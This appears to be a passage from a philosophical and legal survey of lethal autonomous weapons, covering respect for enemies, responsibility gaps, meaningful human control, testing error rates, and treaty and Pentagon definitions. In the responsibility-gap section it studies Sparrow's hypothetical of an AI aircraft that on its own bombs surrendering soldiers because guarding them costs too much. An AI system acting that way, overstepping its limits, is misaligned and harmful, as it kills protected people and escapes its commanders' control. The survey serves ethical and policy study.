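An officer whose weapon is only a tool can still ask this question, but Sparrow suspects that a sophisticated weapon may be more than a tool without being a moral agent. He observes that the more its makers praise its ability to make complex decisions unaided, the harder it is to believe that it simply carries out the officer's intention. If its "agency", or an imitation of agency, comes between the officer's intention and the killing, the officer can no longer claim to acknowledge the humanity of the people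 the weapon kills.

In *A Response to Robert Sparrow*, Jenkins and Purves (2016) say that the difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones is an illusion. An artillery crew that shells a wood doesn't know who is in it. If the gunners can respect people they will never see, it is hard to explain why the officer who launches a drone can't. This reply is effective against any version of the argument that rests only on distance or on not knowing the victim. It doesn't address Sparrow's suggestion that some weapons might have enough agency to break the connection between the person who launches them and the people they kill. Shells certainly lack that agency, and a classifier that scores pictures seems to lack it too.

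They add that if it would be permissible to send soldiers, and sending autonomous weapons instead would kill fewer civilians, then sending the weapons is consistent with respect as we ordinarily understand it. Sparrow had already considered a related argument, that people living in a war zone might prefer the machines. He thinks this preference shows little, because an army that offers villagers a choice between a smaller risk from its robots and a larger one from its soldiers is threatening them either way, and they may have done nothing to bring the war on themselves. He seems right that such a preference isn't consent, but this doesn't show that the army may choose the larger risk for them.

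In his rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), Sparrow defends the idea that some weapons are evil in themselves. He rejects the usual explanation, that such weapons inevitably hit civilians, because an army can lay anti-personnel mines around a base, mark the field and fence it off without endangering any civilian. He thinks extreme suffering doesn't set these weapons apart either, since ordinary weapons also cause it. According to Skerker and colleagues, he also argues that counting the civilians a weapon spares is the wrong way to tell whether using it respects the people it kills.

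He doesn't claim that such a weapon is never worth using. In a note he says that only the most hardline would refuse to use one no matter how many lives were at stake, and that using a weapon that is evil in itself is a "moral tragedy" even when it saves lives. This brings him closer to the pro tanto objection than his language suggests. Skerker and colleagues remain unpersuaded, because starvation, poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims and an autonomous weapon need not be. Someone shot by a drone may suffer exactly as they would if a pilot had shot them.

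Sparrow argues that if an autonomous aircraft is only the officer's tool, then it is part of the means by which the officer kills, and the officer has launched an autonomous aircraft, not a missile. This answers the claim, sometimes made, that the weapon is really the missile, which is the same whether it comes from a helicopter or an autonomous aircraft. So the instrument view doesn't settle whether the instrument is a decent one to use. This is a good point, and it applies to mines as much as drones.

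It leaves open why an autonomous aircraft should be an indecent weapon. Sparrow appeals to the convention already mentioned, that most people see its use as contempt. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to robots that kill, and he compares the campaign for a ban to earlier campaigns against chemical weapons and cluster munitions. People also disputed that those weapons were wrong before they came to take it for granted. But survey answers also depend on the films respondents have seen and on how the question was worded. And a convention can at most make a gesture insulting. If using the drone would save a village from an artillery barrage, it would be strange to choose the barrage to avoid insulting anyone.

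Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect Revisited*, whose subtitle refers to autonomous military operations rather than autonomous weapons. This wider scope matters for the exchange with Jenkins and Purves because their comparison with artillery depends on an officer having picked the wood. If software planned the whole operation as well as flying the drones, there might be no such officer.

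### Handing over a soldier's permission

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins agree with Sparrow that something is wrong with using autonomous weapons, but disagree with him about what it is. They begin with a puzzle about ordinary war. Soldiers have a right not to be killed, like everyone else, yet on the traditional view an enemy who shoots them in battle by the rules does them no wrong. The three suggest that soldiers, by taking on the role, give up their right against attack and in return get permission to attack the enemy. Soldiers don't give up this right to everyone, so a civilian has no permission to kill a soldier in his sleep.

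Soldiers also couldn't give a machine permission to kill them, because a machine can't hold permissions. To hold one, you must be able to have duties, and for that you must grasp why it matters whether you use the permission. On this view, that takes a life of one's own. You learn how much another person's life matters to them from how much yours matters to you, through experiences such as failed projects, fear of death and your grandparents' funerals. A machine could recognise a corpse and obey the laws of war flawlessly without any of this. So an officer can't pass on their own permission to kill to a machine, just as a tax accountant who may read your papers may not send them to another firm.

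This argument does better than the argument from right reasons in one respect. It requires only that soldiers be able to act for moral reasons, not that they do, so it doesn't matter if most soldiers kill out of fear. The paper applies this requirement consistently, claiming that sending trained dogs, small children, or sociopaths who enjoy killing to fight would also wrong the enemy.

But the objection does not apply to the drones now in use. A critic might say that an unsophisticated weapon is just the means by which its user kills, so the user delegates nothing to it. The objection's defenders accept this. They object only to a future weapon that follows the laws of war at least as well as people do and attacks on its own account without being a moral agent. They explain how such a weapon could exist by distinguishing kinds of mistakes. It would get facts and timing right so often that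 it would outdo soldiers without weighing anything.

That explains how a machine could perform well, but not why performing well should turn a tool into something that acts on its own account. An accountant who adds up your income on a calculator hasn't shown your papers to a third party, however accurate the calculator is. If the objection is right, a crude drone that hits twenty lorries wrongs the tank crews it kills no more than a shell would, while the flawless drone that replaces it does a special wrong to every crew it kills. An army could then avoid the special wrong by keeping its software bad. The objection would escape this result if the better weapon differed in some further way, such as having goals of its own, but then that difference would matter rather than the accuracy.

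The paper's claims are modest. It aims to explain why so many people feel horror at dying by robot, and it says that a defender of autonomous weapons needn't accept its theory of soldiers' rights. One of its three authors admits to finding death by robot no worse than death by terrorist.

### Death by algorithm

Diplomats and campaigners usually make the point in terms of dignity, the worth that every person has and that nobody may trade away. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer and then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued in a 2013 report that machines lack both morality and mortality and so should not have the power of life and death over people. He thought it might be inherently wrong to let them decide even if they saved lives overall. He later called the result "death by algorithm", in which a person counts as a target and not as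 a complete and unique human being. *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, quotes the UN Secretary-General as saying that some decisions must always remain human, "none more than taking a human life".

Heller argues that critics idealise human soldiers in several ways, including by supposing that only humans can kill with dignity. Burning to death in a tank involves little dignity, whoever fired the shell. A defender of Heyns has to say that dignity concerns how somebody reached the decision to kill rather than how the death felt.

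That defence can mean two things. When Heyns says that machines lack morality and mortality, he seems to be talking about what the machine is. But his complaint that people become mere targets is about how other people have arranged to treat them. We can test which of these matters by replacing the machine with a clerk who receives descriptions of vehicles and, under strict orders not to think about them, approves every one with a turret. The clerk has a conscience and will die some day, but gives the crews no more consideration than the drone would, so anyone who objects to the drone should also object to the clerk. The important thing therefore seems to be whether somebody considered the people about to die, and the machine's nature matters only because it makes the machine unable to consider them.

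A soldier who considers the people he might kill may decide to spare them. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people can feel mercy and choose not to kill even where killing would be permissible. Surrender also depends on the enemy being able to accept it. Sparrow thinks it would be very hard for any machine short of human-level intelligence to tell a badly wounded soldier from one lying in ambush, though progress in AI since 2016 makes this less certain. But using an autonomous weapon only takes away a chance of mercy where there was one. Nobody can surrender to a shell in flight, and bomber crews rarely know whether the people below have tried to surrender.

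If victims are owed a person's attention at the moment of attack, landmines fail completely to provide it. When a mine explodes under a driver, nobody has considered who that driver is. The driver can't surrender to a pressure plate, and the mine will explode even if the driver is a child or a doctor. On this ground, all mines, including anti-vehicle mines, deserve the same condemnation as autonomous drones. Firing artillery into a wood is slightly less objectionable, because a commander decided to attack that place at that time.

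Skerker and colleagues read Nagel differently, and their reading makes the mine worse than the drone. They think he is concerned with why the victim became a target. A soldier receives some respect when the enemy attacks him for something he chose to do, such as joining an army, and none when the enemy attacks him for his ethnicity or for happening to be there. A weapon that discriminates well can meet this standard without having any attitude to anyone. A drone that strikes tanks but not lorries attacks people because they are in a tank. A plain mine attacks people because their vehicle is heavy, and that doesn't justify killing them.

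## Can the person who deploys the weapon still control it and answer for it?

A classifier could make a moral difference without having a mind. A soldier who buries a mine knows what will set it off, but an officer who launches a drone can't predict exactly what its classifier will classify as a tank. If people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires knowing roughly what a weapon will do, the officer may be less responsible than the soldier. If the drone kills people by mistake, their families may then have nobody to blame.

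### The argument that nobody is responsible

The problem got its name in 2004, when Matthias asked in *The responsibility gap* who answers for machines that learn. An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine does in normal use. People who follow the manual accept responsibility for the results, and the maker answers for anything the machine does that the manual doesn't describe. The manual can be unwritten. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is to blame, but if the candle explodes, its maker is, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

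A machine that learns disrupts this arrangement, because no manual can state everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The makers could not have predicted this, since the lift had changed its own settings after they sold it. Nobody in the building did anything wrong either.

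Sparrow applied the problem to war in 2007. His example is an aircraft, flown by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would cost too much. Nothing has malfunctioned. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes trial, so Sparrow asks whom we should try instead. Put together, the two arguments run roughly like this:

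1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold somebody responsible for the wrongful deaths it typically causes.
2. We can fairly hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it.
3. The programmers did not control whom the weapon killed, because its behaviour depends on what it learned, and they may have warned the army about its limits.
4. The commander did not control this either, because the commander's orders influenced the weapon's choice without settling it.
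5. The weapon cannot be responsible, because it would make no sense to blame or punish it.
6. Nobody else is in a position to answer for the deaths.
7. So the army may not use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the opening premise by arguing that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who is responsible and what that person's reasons were. He allows for the occasional accidental death that is nobody's fault, so a weapon fails his test only if such deaths are typical of it.

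Matthias and Sparrow have different reasons for thinking that people lose control. Matthias thinks a learning machine's unpredictability is enough. Sparrow disagrees, because gunners can't predict exactly where a shell will land either, but they still answer for it because they accepted the risk when they fired. He says the same of the autonomous weapons that existed in 2007. He thinks control breaks down only when a weapon really chooses its own targets, in a sense he admits remains somewhat mysterious.

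Sparrow's version therefore applies only to weapons with goals of their own, which today's drones don't have. Matthias's version fits the drone better, though imperfectly, because the lift keeps learning while people use it and the drone usually doesn't. But Matthias also relies on the difficulty of reading what a trained network has learned, and that difficulty applies equally to the drone.

### Pressing the start button

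The simplest argument for holding the commander responsible is that the commander could have chosen not to deploy the weapon. Calderonio argues that every program needs somebody to start it, and that a commander who starts an autonomous weapon can foresee that it may make mistakes. Sparrow had compared programmers to parents, who stop being responsible for their children once the children leave home. Calderonio answers that a program, unlike a child, never becomes independent, because someone always has to activate it.

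Someone who presses a start button controls whether a process begins, but has much less control over what it does. Calderonio partly concedes this in the example of a car factory whose robots improvise when a part is missing. Holding the person who pressed the button responsible for the whole outcome "may be too much", Calderonio writes, since that person could neither foresee nor control the change. Similarly, an officer who launches a drone with a learned rule can know that it will make some mistakes without knowing that it will mistake a bus under a tarpaulin for a missile launcher. Calderonio claims only to narrow the responsibility gap, perhaps without closing it.

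A more careful reply is that the officer who deploys the weapon controls the risk it creates, though not which target it hits. Suppose people control an outcome if they could give an order that would reliably bring it about, and it wouldn't happen without the order. An officer who sends a drone to search a district for tanks doesn't control whether it destroys a particular vehicle, because in slightly different light or traffic it might have struck another one, or none. But the officer does control whether the drone puts vehicles in the district at risk, since it wouldn't if it were never launched. So the officer answers for imposing that risk, despite not choosing the victims. Similarly, someone who drops bricks from a motorway bridge at night is responsible for the danger to drivers, even though they can't say which car a brick will hit.

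This reply refutes the claim that commanders control nothing, but it leaves out what they know. The person on the bridge knows what a brick does to a windscreen, but an officer may not know how often a drone will make mistakes. Suppose testers told the officer that the drone mistakes 2 per cent of harmless objects for targets, but distribution shift raises the rate to 10 per cent in this district. The officer controlled whether people faced the larger risk but knowingly accepted only the smaller one. If neither the officer nor the testers were careless, Robillard would call the extra wrong attacks an accident.

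One such accident is no worse than a shell with a hidden crack. But if every new district differs from the test range in ways nobody can list beforehand, these accidents will be typical of the weapon, and Sparrow's argument applies again. Mines seldom have this problem because armies know what sets them off.

Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep control and responsibility if they use such systems to extend their will. That seems right, but a drone extends an officer's will only as far as the officer can predict what it will do.

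### An acceptable risk

Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, accept that some of the deaths autonomous weapons cause will be nobody's fault. They deny that this is a reason to give up the weapons. They think the important question is whether the weapons distribute risk fairly.

Some writers compare an autonomous weapon to a bridge. An engineer designs a bridge to withstand certain loads, temperatures and earthquakes, and an official checks the work. If the bridge collapses because somebody drives a seven-ton lorry over it when the limit is five, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame. But if a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money needed to make it survive such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

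Simpson and Müller use "tolerance level" to mean the reliability that a system ought to have. Governments would set the level for autonomous weapons, engineers would build to it, and commanders would use the weapons only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed at their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If nobody failed, there might still be tragic deaths for which nobody was to blame.

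We can judge the reliability of some products only over many uses. If regulators allow a malaria drug to cause hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, a single hallucinating patient doesn't show that the drug is faulty. In the same way, Simpson and Müller say, an army might be justified in using a weapon that attacks one civilian for every hundred combatants, even though each of those civilians had a right not to be attacked. Matthias rejects this reasoning in a footnote, saying that a statistic about how most lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. They disagree about whether someone must answer for every wrongful death, and Simpson and Müller think not, whether the death happens in war or on a bridge.

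Simpson and Müller set a demanding standard for risk. Autonomous weapons must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than human soldiers would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. An army also may not lower the total risk by concentrating it on a few people. In an example they borrow from the philosopher James Lenman, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 of them to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another almost removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the other million, leaving 11 expected deaths. The million have a good complaint against the second policy, even though it leads to fewer expected deaths. Simpson and Müller think that the enemy's civilians would have no such complaint about autonomous weapons, because they too would be safer than before, even though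 the soldiers who stay at home would gain most.

That answer works only if every group of civilians is safer, which is hard to establish when the weapon learned its rule. Suppose 10,000 civilians drive through a war zone, 100 on tractors and the rest in cars. Soldiers would mistakenly kill one driver in 1,000, whatever the vehicle, for a total of ten deaths. Drones would mistakenly kill one in 10,000 car drivers and one in 100 tractor drivers, for a total of about two. Fewer people would die, but a tractor driver would be ten times more likely to be killed. By Simpson and Müller's standard, this is unfair to the tractor drivers. An army that lays mines at least knows that heavy vehicles bear the risk, and can warn their drivers. With a classifier, nobody chose to put tractor drivers at greater risk, and the army may not notice until drones have destroyed several tractors.

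A learned rule also weakens the comparison with a bridge. Engineers can post a bridge's maximum load because they know what makes bridges collapse. Nobody can state a similar limit for a classifier, because nobody knows which mixtures of snow, shadow and tarpaulin will push an object's score over the threshold. It is therefore hard to blame a commander for using the classifier beyond its limits.

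### Tracking and tracing

Article 36's phrase "meaningful human control" caught on partly because it refers to the quality of control, whereas the older phrase "in the loop" seemed to require only that a person be present. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp 2022) notes that people now use Article 36's phrase in many contexts besides weapons.

An engineer can't tell from the phrase what to build. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to make it more specific with a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people are responsible for an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is their own. A person with a severe phobia of open spaces may see good reason to go out and help an injured neighbour and still be unable to do it, so we don't blame them. But someone who settles an important matter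 by tossing a coin is responsible for the result, because they chose to decide that way.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of how its users decide, and derive two conditions for control from this. One, which they call tracking, requires the weapon, together with the people and equipment around it, to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. For example, if a building is being attacked because enemy soldiers are inside, the attack should stop if children go in.

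Tracking depends on what would happen in other circumstances, so a weapon can hit the right target and still fail the tracking condition. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow around them failed it even when its answers were right. People must also be able to demonstrate and check that the weapon responds as it should.

Their other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person who helped to design or use the weapon be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for it. The name comes from the way we trace blame back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but answers for the crash because of the earlier decision to drink.

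The same person has to understand both the weapon's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the weapon's limits but assume that only the commander is responsible for how the army uses it, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody then meets the tracing condition and there is a responsibility gap. This gap comes entirely from how people have divided up their knowledge and duties, so it can arise even if the weapon isn't an agent in any sense.

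An attack can meet both conditions and still be wrong. If a commander deliberately uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is responding to the commander's reasons, and the commander understands it well enough to stand trial. So whether a weapon meets the tracking condition depends on whose reasons count, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven admit that whose reasons count is a moral question.

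### A minefield, a torpedo and a drone over a town

Suppose the relevant reasons are to destroy enemy forces and to spare everyone else. Army engineers lay anti-vehicle mines across a valley, fence off the field and put up warning signs. The field easily passes tracing, because the officer in charge knows that anything heavy enough will set off a mine, and knows who will have to explain it if a school bus does. But each mine fails tracking, because its pressure plate responds the same way to a school bus as to a tank. An anti-personnel mine also fails tracking, because it responds the same way to a civilian's foot as to an enemy soldier's.

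The fence makes up for part of this failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that people can meet the tracking condition by changing a machine's surroundings, as when a city gives driverless cars their own lanes because the cars can't deal safely with cyclists. As long as the fence stands and local people understand the signs, the vehicles that enter the minefield will mostly be the enemy's, so the field as a whole comes close to doing what the officer wants. If the fence falls down and nobody repairs it, the mines alone don't meet the tracking condition.

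A homing torpedo in the open sea does better. The helicopter crew that drops a Mark 46 on a sonar contact knows what the torpedo will chase, so the attack meets the tracing condition. The torpedo can't tell an enemy submarine from a friendly one, but the crew has checked that no friendly submarines are nearby, and there are no fishing boats at that depth. The torpedo will therefore either hit something the crew has reason to destroy or hit nothing. It also runs for only a few minutes, so the crew's reasons have little time to change. In a crowded strait, the same torpedo might hit something the crew has no reason to destroy.

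A drone searching a town for armoured vehicles can have the opposite problem to the mine's. Its classifier separates tanks from buses, ambulances and most lorries, so it responds to far more of what the officer cares about than a pressure plate does. Even if it does this almost perfectly over this town, and so largely passes tracking, it may still fail tracing, because perhaps nobody is in a position to understand what the drone can do there. The engineers know how they trained the classifier but have never seen the town, and the officer who knows the town has no idea how the classifier will score a bus half hidden by a fallen awning.

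Someone might object that a drone nobody understands fails tracking too, since people have to be able to show that it responds to their reasons. That is a fair reading of the condition, and it means the drone fails both conditions until somebody has tested it in enough situations like those in the town.

DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from an American defence institute, objects that human decisions in combat have always been opaque too, because fear, faulty memory and lack of time shape them. It's true that an officer can't see inside a soldier's head any more than inside a network. But when a soldier makes a terrible decision that kills someone, we can put the soldier on trial, so someone can answer for the death even if the officer couldn't know what the soldier was thinking.

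### Limits, tests and certificates

Armies can improve their control of a weapon by limiting how long it searches. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) uses the example of an expert archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull. The archer's control over the arrow still depends on how long it flies and what could blow it off course in that time. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles an hour drive into the area a drone is watching, and it mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets. It would make an average of 0.3 wrong attacks in half an hour of searching and six in ten hours.

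A smaller search area also lets the officer find out what is in it before the launch. Limits on the type of target can help just as much. In 2016 Simpson and Müller thought it feasible that within a decade autonomous weapons would accurately tell armoured vehicles and artillery from ordinary vehicles, since both usually have distinctive shapes and heat signatures. They suggested using such weapons to patrol a border against infiltrating armour. All these limits reduce the number of things that the weapon has to respond to correctly and that someone has to understand.

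An army can also require the weapon to call off an attack if it loses contact. Devitt describes a drone that normally checks its identification of a target with a human operator and against other intelligence. If jamming leaves it with only its camera, it may no longer have enough evidence to attack and may have to withdraw. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit weapons that leave people out of the loop, but thinks some weapons may be acceptable under strict conditions if a person is "on the loop", which usually means that the person is watching and can step in. Armies won't like either rule, because jamming is one of the main reasons they want drones that can operate alone.

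These limits help little unless somebody knows how the weapon behaves within them, and with a learned rule that requires testing. Simpson and Müller want public authorities to license autonomous weapons only after thorough tests and inspection. Suppose a government allows at most one false alarm for every 10,000 harmless objects. A classifier with exactly that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 harmless objects without a false alarm (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05). So if testers show a classifier 30,000 harmless objects and it raises no false alarms, they can be fairly confident that its rate is below the limit.

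That confidence doesn't extend to every kind of object, or to places where objects look different from those in the test. If 300 of the 30,000 were tractors, the same calculation shows only that the classifier probably mistakes fewer than one tractor in a hundred.

A certificate also covers only the version that the testers tested. Each time Ukrainian companies retrain a model, they get a slightly different classification rule. The army then has to choose between a certified classifier that is out of date and a current one that nobody has properly tested.

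Commanders have a lot to understand even if the tests are good. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including whether the enemy could tamper with the software, whether staff could switch the weapon off at once, and how well the staff have trained. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite his list, doubt that generals will manage all this merely because the official procedure requires it.

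They also cite the engineer M. L. Cummings, among others, for the claim that people who increasingly depend on computers to make decisions can come to feel less responsible for the results. A certificate could have the same effect if it leads a commander to assume that the experts have thought of everything. The commander would then fail the tracing condition because of a certificate that was meant to help.

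DKI APCSS argues that AI systems can log the information they used and the options they rejected, often more objectively than people can, and that after an attack this gives investigators the evidence to hold a commander to account. That is a good answer to the worry that everyone involved will blame someone else. Logs are less helpful when a drone destroys itself, unless it transmits them first, and the ten drones near Chasiv Yar sent back nothing. Even a complete record may contain only the picture and a score of 0.95, without showing what in the picture raised the score. Logs also can't solve what DKI APCSS calls the ethical problem with these systems, which is that they may not be predictable enough.

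### Approving every strike

The obvious way to keep a person in control is to have one approve every strike. When Sparrow contacted the manager of the US Army's main robotics programme for his 2007 paper, the manager was quick to insist that a human operator would approve each one. Some writers, including Peter Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell, think a person must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Others reply that commanders who plan an attack properly, for example by following NATO's targeting procedures, control it well enough without approving each strike.

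Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with neither side completely. They think people can control a weapon from far away and long beforehand, as the drunk driver example suggests. But they don't think it is enough for a commander to follow a procedure without understanding the weapon, or for a person to approve strikes without understanding them.

At the peak rate of 80 targets an hour that Schwarz and Renic cite from a report on Project Maven, an officer has 45 seconds for each. Suppose that nine out of ten of the software's suggestions are right, which leaves eight mistakes an hour. An officer who sees only the picture the software used will catch the obvious mistakes, but the more dangerous ones are lorries that look like missile launchers. If the officer catches two of the eight, six wrong attacks go ahead with the officer's approval. More time would help only if the officer could do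 something with it, such as send another drone to look from the other side. The Marine colonel in Somalia spared the children by waiting, which an officer with 79 more targets to approve that hour can't do.

Armies also have reasons to make approval quicker and eventually to drop it. Sparrow predicted in 2007 that combat, especially in the air, would become too fast for people to make the decisions, and that the radio link to an operator would be an obvious target. Once one country could do without the operator, others would have a strong incentive to do the same. Matthias had noticed the same difficulty in a civilian case, a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist. Having an expert check each diagnosis would solve the problem of responsibility, but if there were enough experts to do that, nobody would need the program.

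A rushed approval may be worse than none, because it lets others blame someone who had little control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that blaming people who lacked the necessary knowledge or opportunity may be unfair, and that courts may find it hard to convict them. The officer with 45 seconds per target is a poor candidate for responsibility if the superiors who set the pace knew how often the software was wrong. Those superiors had the time and information to decide differently, so a court should question them first.

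## Where do laws and governments draw the line?

Courts and armies need tests that an inspector or an officer can apply, even while philosophers disagree about whether a classifier decides anything. In the treaties and military policies now in force, the test is mostly who or what sets off the attack. None of their definitions depends on whether a weapon learned its rule from examples or an engineer wrote it. That difference matters, if at all, in the rules for testing weapons.

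### Mines, and shells that look for tanks

The 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines covers mines designed to explode through "the presence, proximity or contact of a person". This includes mines with a pressure plate, a tripwire or a camera, as long as the victim sets them off. The treaty doesn't cover a charge that a soldier fires by hand on seeing an enemy patrol, even if the explosive is the same.

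Suppose engineers gave an anti-personnel mine a classifier, so that it ignored farmers and children and exploded only near soldiers in enemy uniform. The mine would still be illegal, however accurate the classifier was, because a person's presence would still set it off. A mine that a soldier sets off with a switch would still be legal, even if the soldier was exhausted and made more mistakes than the classifier. Schwarz and Renic would want this result, but Heller would not. It also has a practical advantage, since it is much easier to check who sets off a mine than how accurate its classifier is.

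The treaty also covers only munitions placed on, under or near the ground or another surface, so a drone that flies around looking for people is not a mine. If it landed beside a path and waited with its camera on until somebody walked past, it arguably would be one. The treaty does not ban mines meant for vehicles, so the mine that destroyed the lorry in the opening example is legal under this treaty, though a weaker set of international rules applies to it. The United States and Russia never joined the treaty.

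The 2008 convention on cluster munitions treats sensors differently. It bans shells and bombs that scatter small bomblets, because the bomblets hit everything over a wide area and many fail to explode on landing but can explode later when someone picks them up. It makes an exception for a munition with fewer than ten bomblets if each weighs more than four kilograms, can destroy and deactivate itself electronically, and is designed "to detect and engage a single target object". The German SMArt 155 artillery shell, for example, releases two bomblets that scan the ground for vehicles as they fall.

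A sensor that finds its own target therefore helps to make a bomblet legal, while a sensor that a person sets off makes a mine illegal. The two treaties are consistent if what matters is where a weapon searches and for how long. A bomblet searches a patch a couple of hundred metres across for a few seconds, in a place that gunners have just chosen, whereas a mine can wait for thirty years. Neither treaty sets an acceptable error rate, so a bomblet that fires at a bus because its engine is as warm as a tank's still counts as having detected and engaged a single target object.

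### Which weapons count as autonomous

The Red Cross definition, which is based on sensors and a target profile, includes mines. American policy starts from a similar idea but excludes them. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A mine could fit that wording, but the directive lists mines among the things it doesn't apply to, along with unguided munitions and cyber weapons, without giving a reason. The most likely explanation is administrative, since the United States has a separate policy on landmines, and nothing in the text suggests that a pressure plate is too simple to select a target.

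The directive is clearer about what counts as selecting a target. Like the expert group of states, it distinguishes naming a particular formation from naming a class of targets, and it calls a weapon semi-autonomous if the operator has picked the particular target. Heller's officer chooses only a kind of target, so under the directive the officer has launched an autonomous weapon. This classification doesn't show that the officer failed to make a decision.

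Some weapons that differ in only one respect show where the lines fall:

| Weapon | Learned rule? | Banned by the mine treaty? | Autonomous for the Red Cross? | Autonomous under the US directive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine, pressure plate | No | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Anti-personnel mine, classifier | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| Anti-vehicle mine, pressure plate | No | No | Yes | Not covered |
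| Anti-vehicle mine, classifier | Yes | No | Yes | Not covered |
| Drone searching for hot engines by a hand-written rule | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Drone searching for tanks with a classifier | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missile with a classifier, fired at a tank that a gunner chose | Yes | No | No | No, semi-autonomous |

Replacing a hand-written rule with a learned one does not change any of the answers. The entries for mines with classifiers are the least certain. The directive covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically, so a weapon like CAPTOR, a mine that releases a homing torpedo, seems to belong on both its list of covered weapons and its list of exclusions.

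Leaving mines out matches a common intuition, which the Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* tried to explain to American legislators in 2016. It argued that asking only whether a human chose the target is both too broad and too narrow a test. A cruise missile fired at a base kills whoever happens to be there, and nobody calls the missile autonomous. A robot sent with a gun to kill everyone at the same base does seem autonomous, although the order is the same. The paper proposed two scales: how precisely people specify the target in advance, by place, time and description, and how much freedom the weapon has in carrying out the attack. A landmine has almost no freedom because it can only explode where it lies, while a robotic tank guarding a perimeter has a lot.

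Neither scale measures whether a weapon uses machine learning. Adding a classifier to a mine doesn't give it any new way to act, and a drone could circle, follow a vehicle or turn back using only a few pages of ordinary code. But learning makes it harder to tell how precisely people have specified the target, because the description of a tank that the drone actually uses is in its classifier's weights.

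### What the Pentagon requires of a learned rule

The US directive allows autonomous weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. A deputy secretary can waive this review in an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt. A ship's gun like the Phalanx counts as autonomous in its automatic mode, but it needs no review because its crew supervises it and it defends them against incoming missiles. In practice, the Pentagon most closely reviews weapons that attack people or operate without supervision.

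Extra duties apply when a weapon uses AI. Testers have to confirm that it is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Its development must follow five principles, including that relevant staff understand how it works and that operators can switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. An approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially. A drone that passed on summer footage might well need one before it is used in snow. If engineers retrain a classifier every fortnight, officials have to judge whether each update is a substantial change that requires another review.

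These rules treat a trained classifier as a reason for more testing, so its difference from a simple sensor trigger is a matter of degree. They don't specify how many wrong attacks are too many. The directive calls for reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", which it says doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. That leaves Pentagon officials to choose the threshold.

The directive may soon change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that President Trump had ordered the Pentagon to update it by early September 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Senator Ruben Gallego asked what the department was doing to keep a 90-day rewrite from endangering American and allied troops. The deadline has passed, apparently without a new version. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons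 Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favoured updating the existing definitions.

### What states agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) recounts that in 2023 members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and circulated successive drafts.

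The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December draft, described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This definition is also based on function and doesn't mention AI or learning. The word "identify" might exclude a pressure plate, which doesn't identify anything in the ordinary sense. By contrast, the Red Cross definition requires only a match with a profile, and a weight above the plate's limit is a match.

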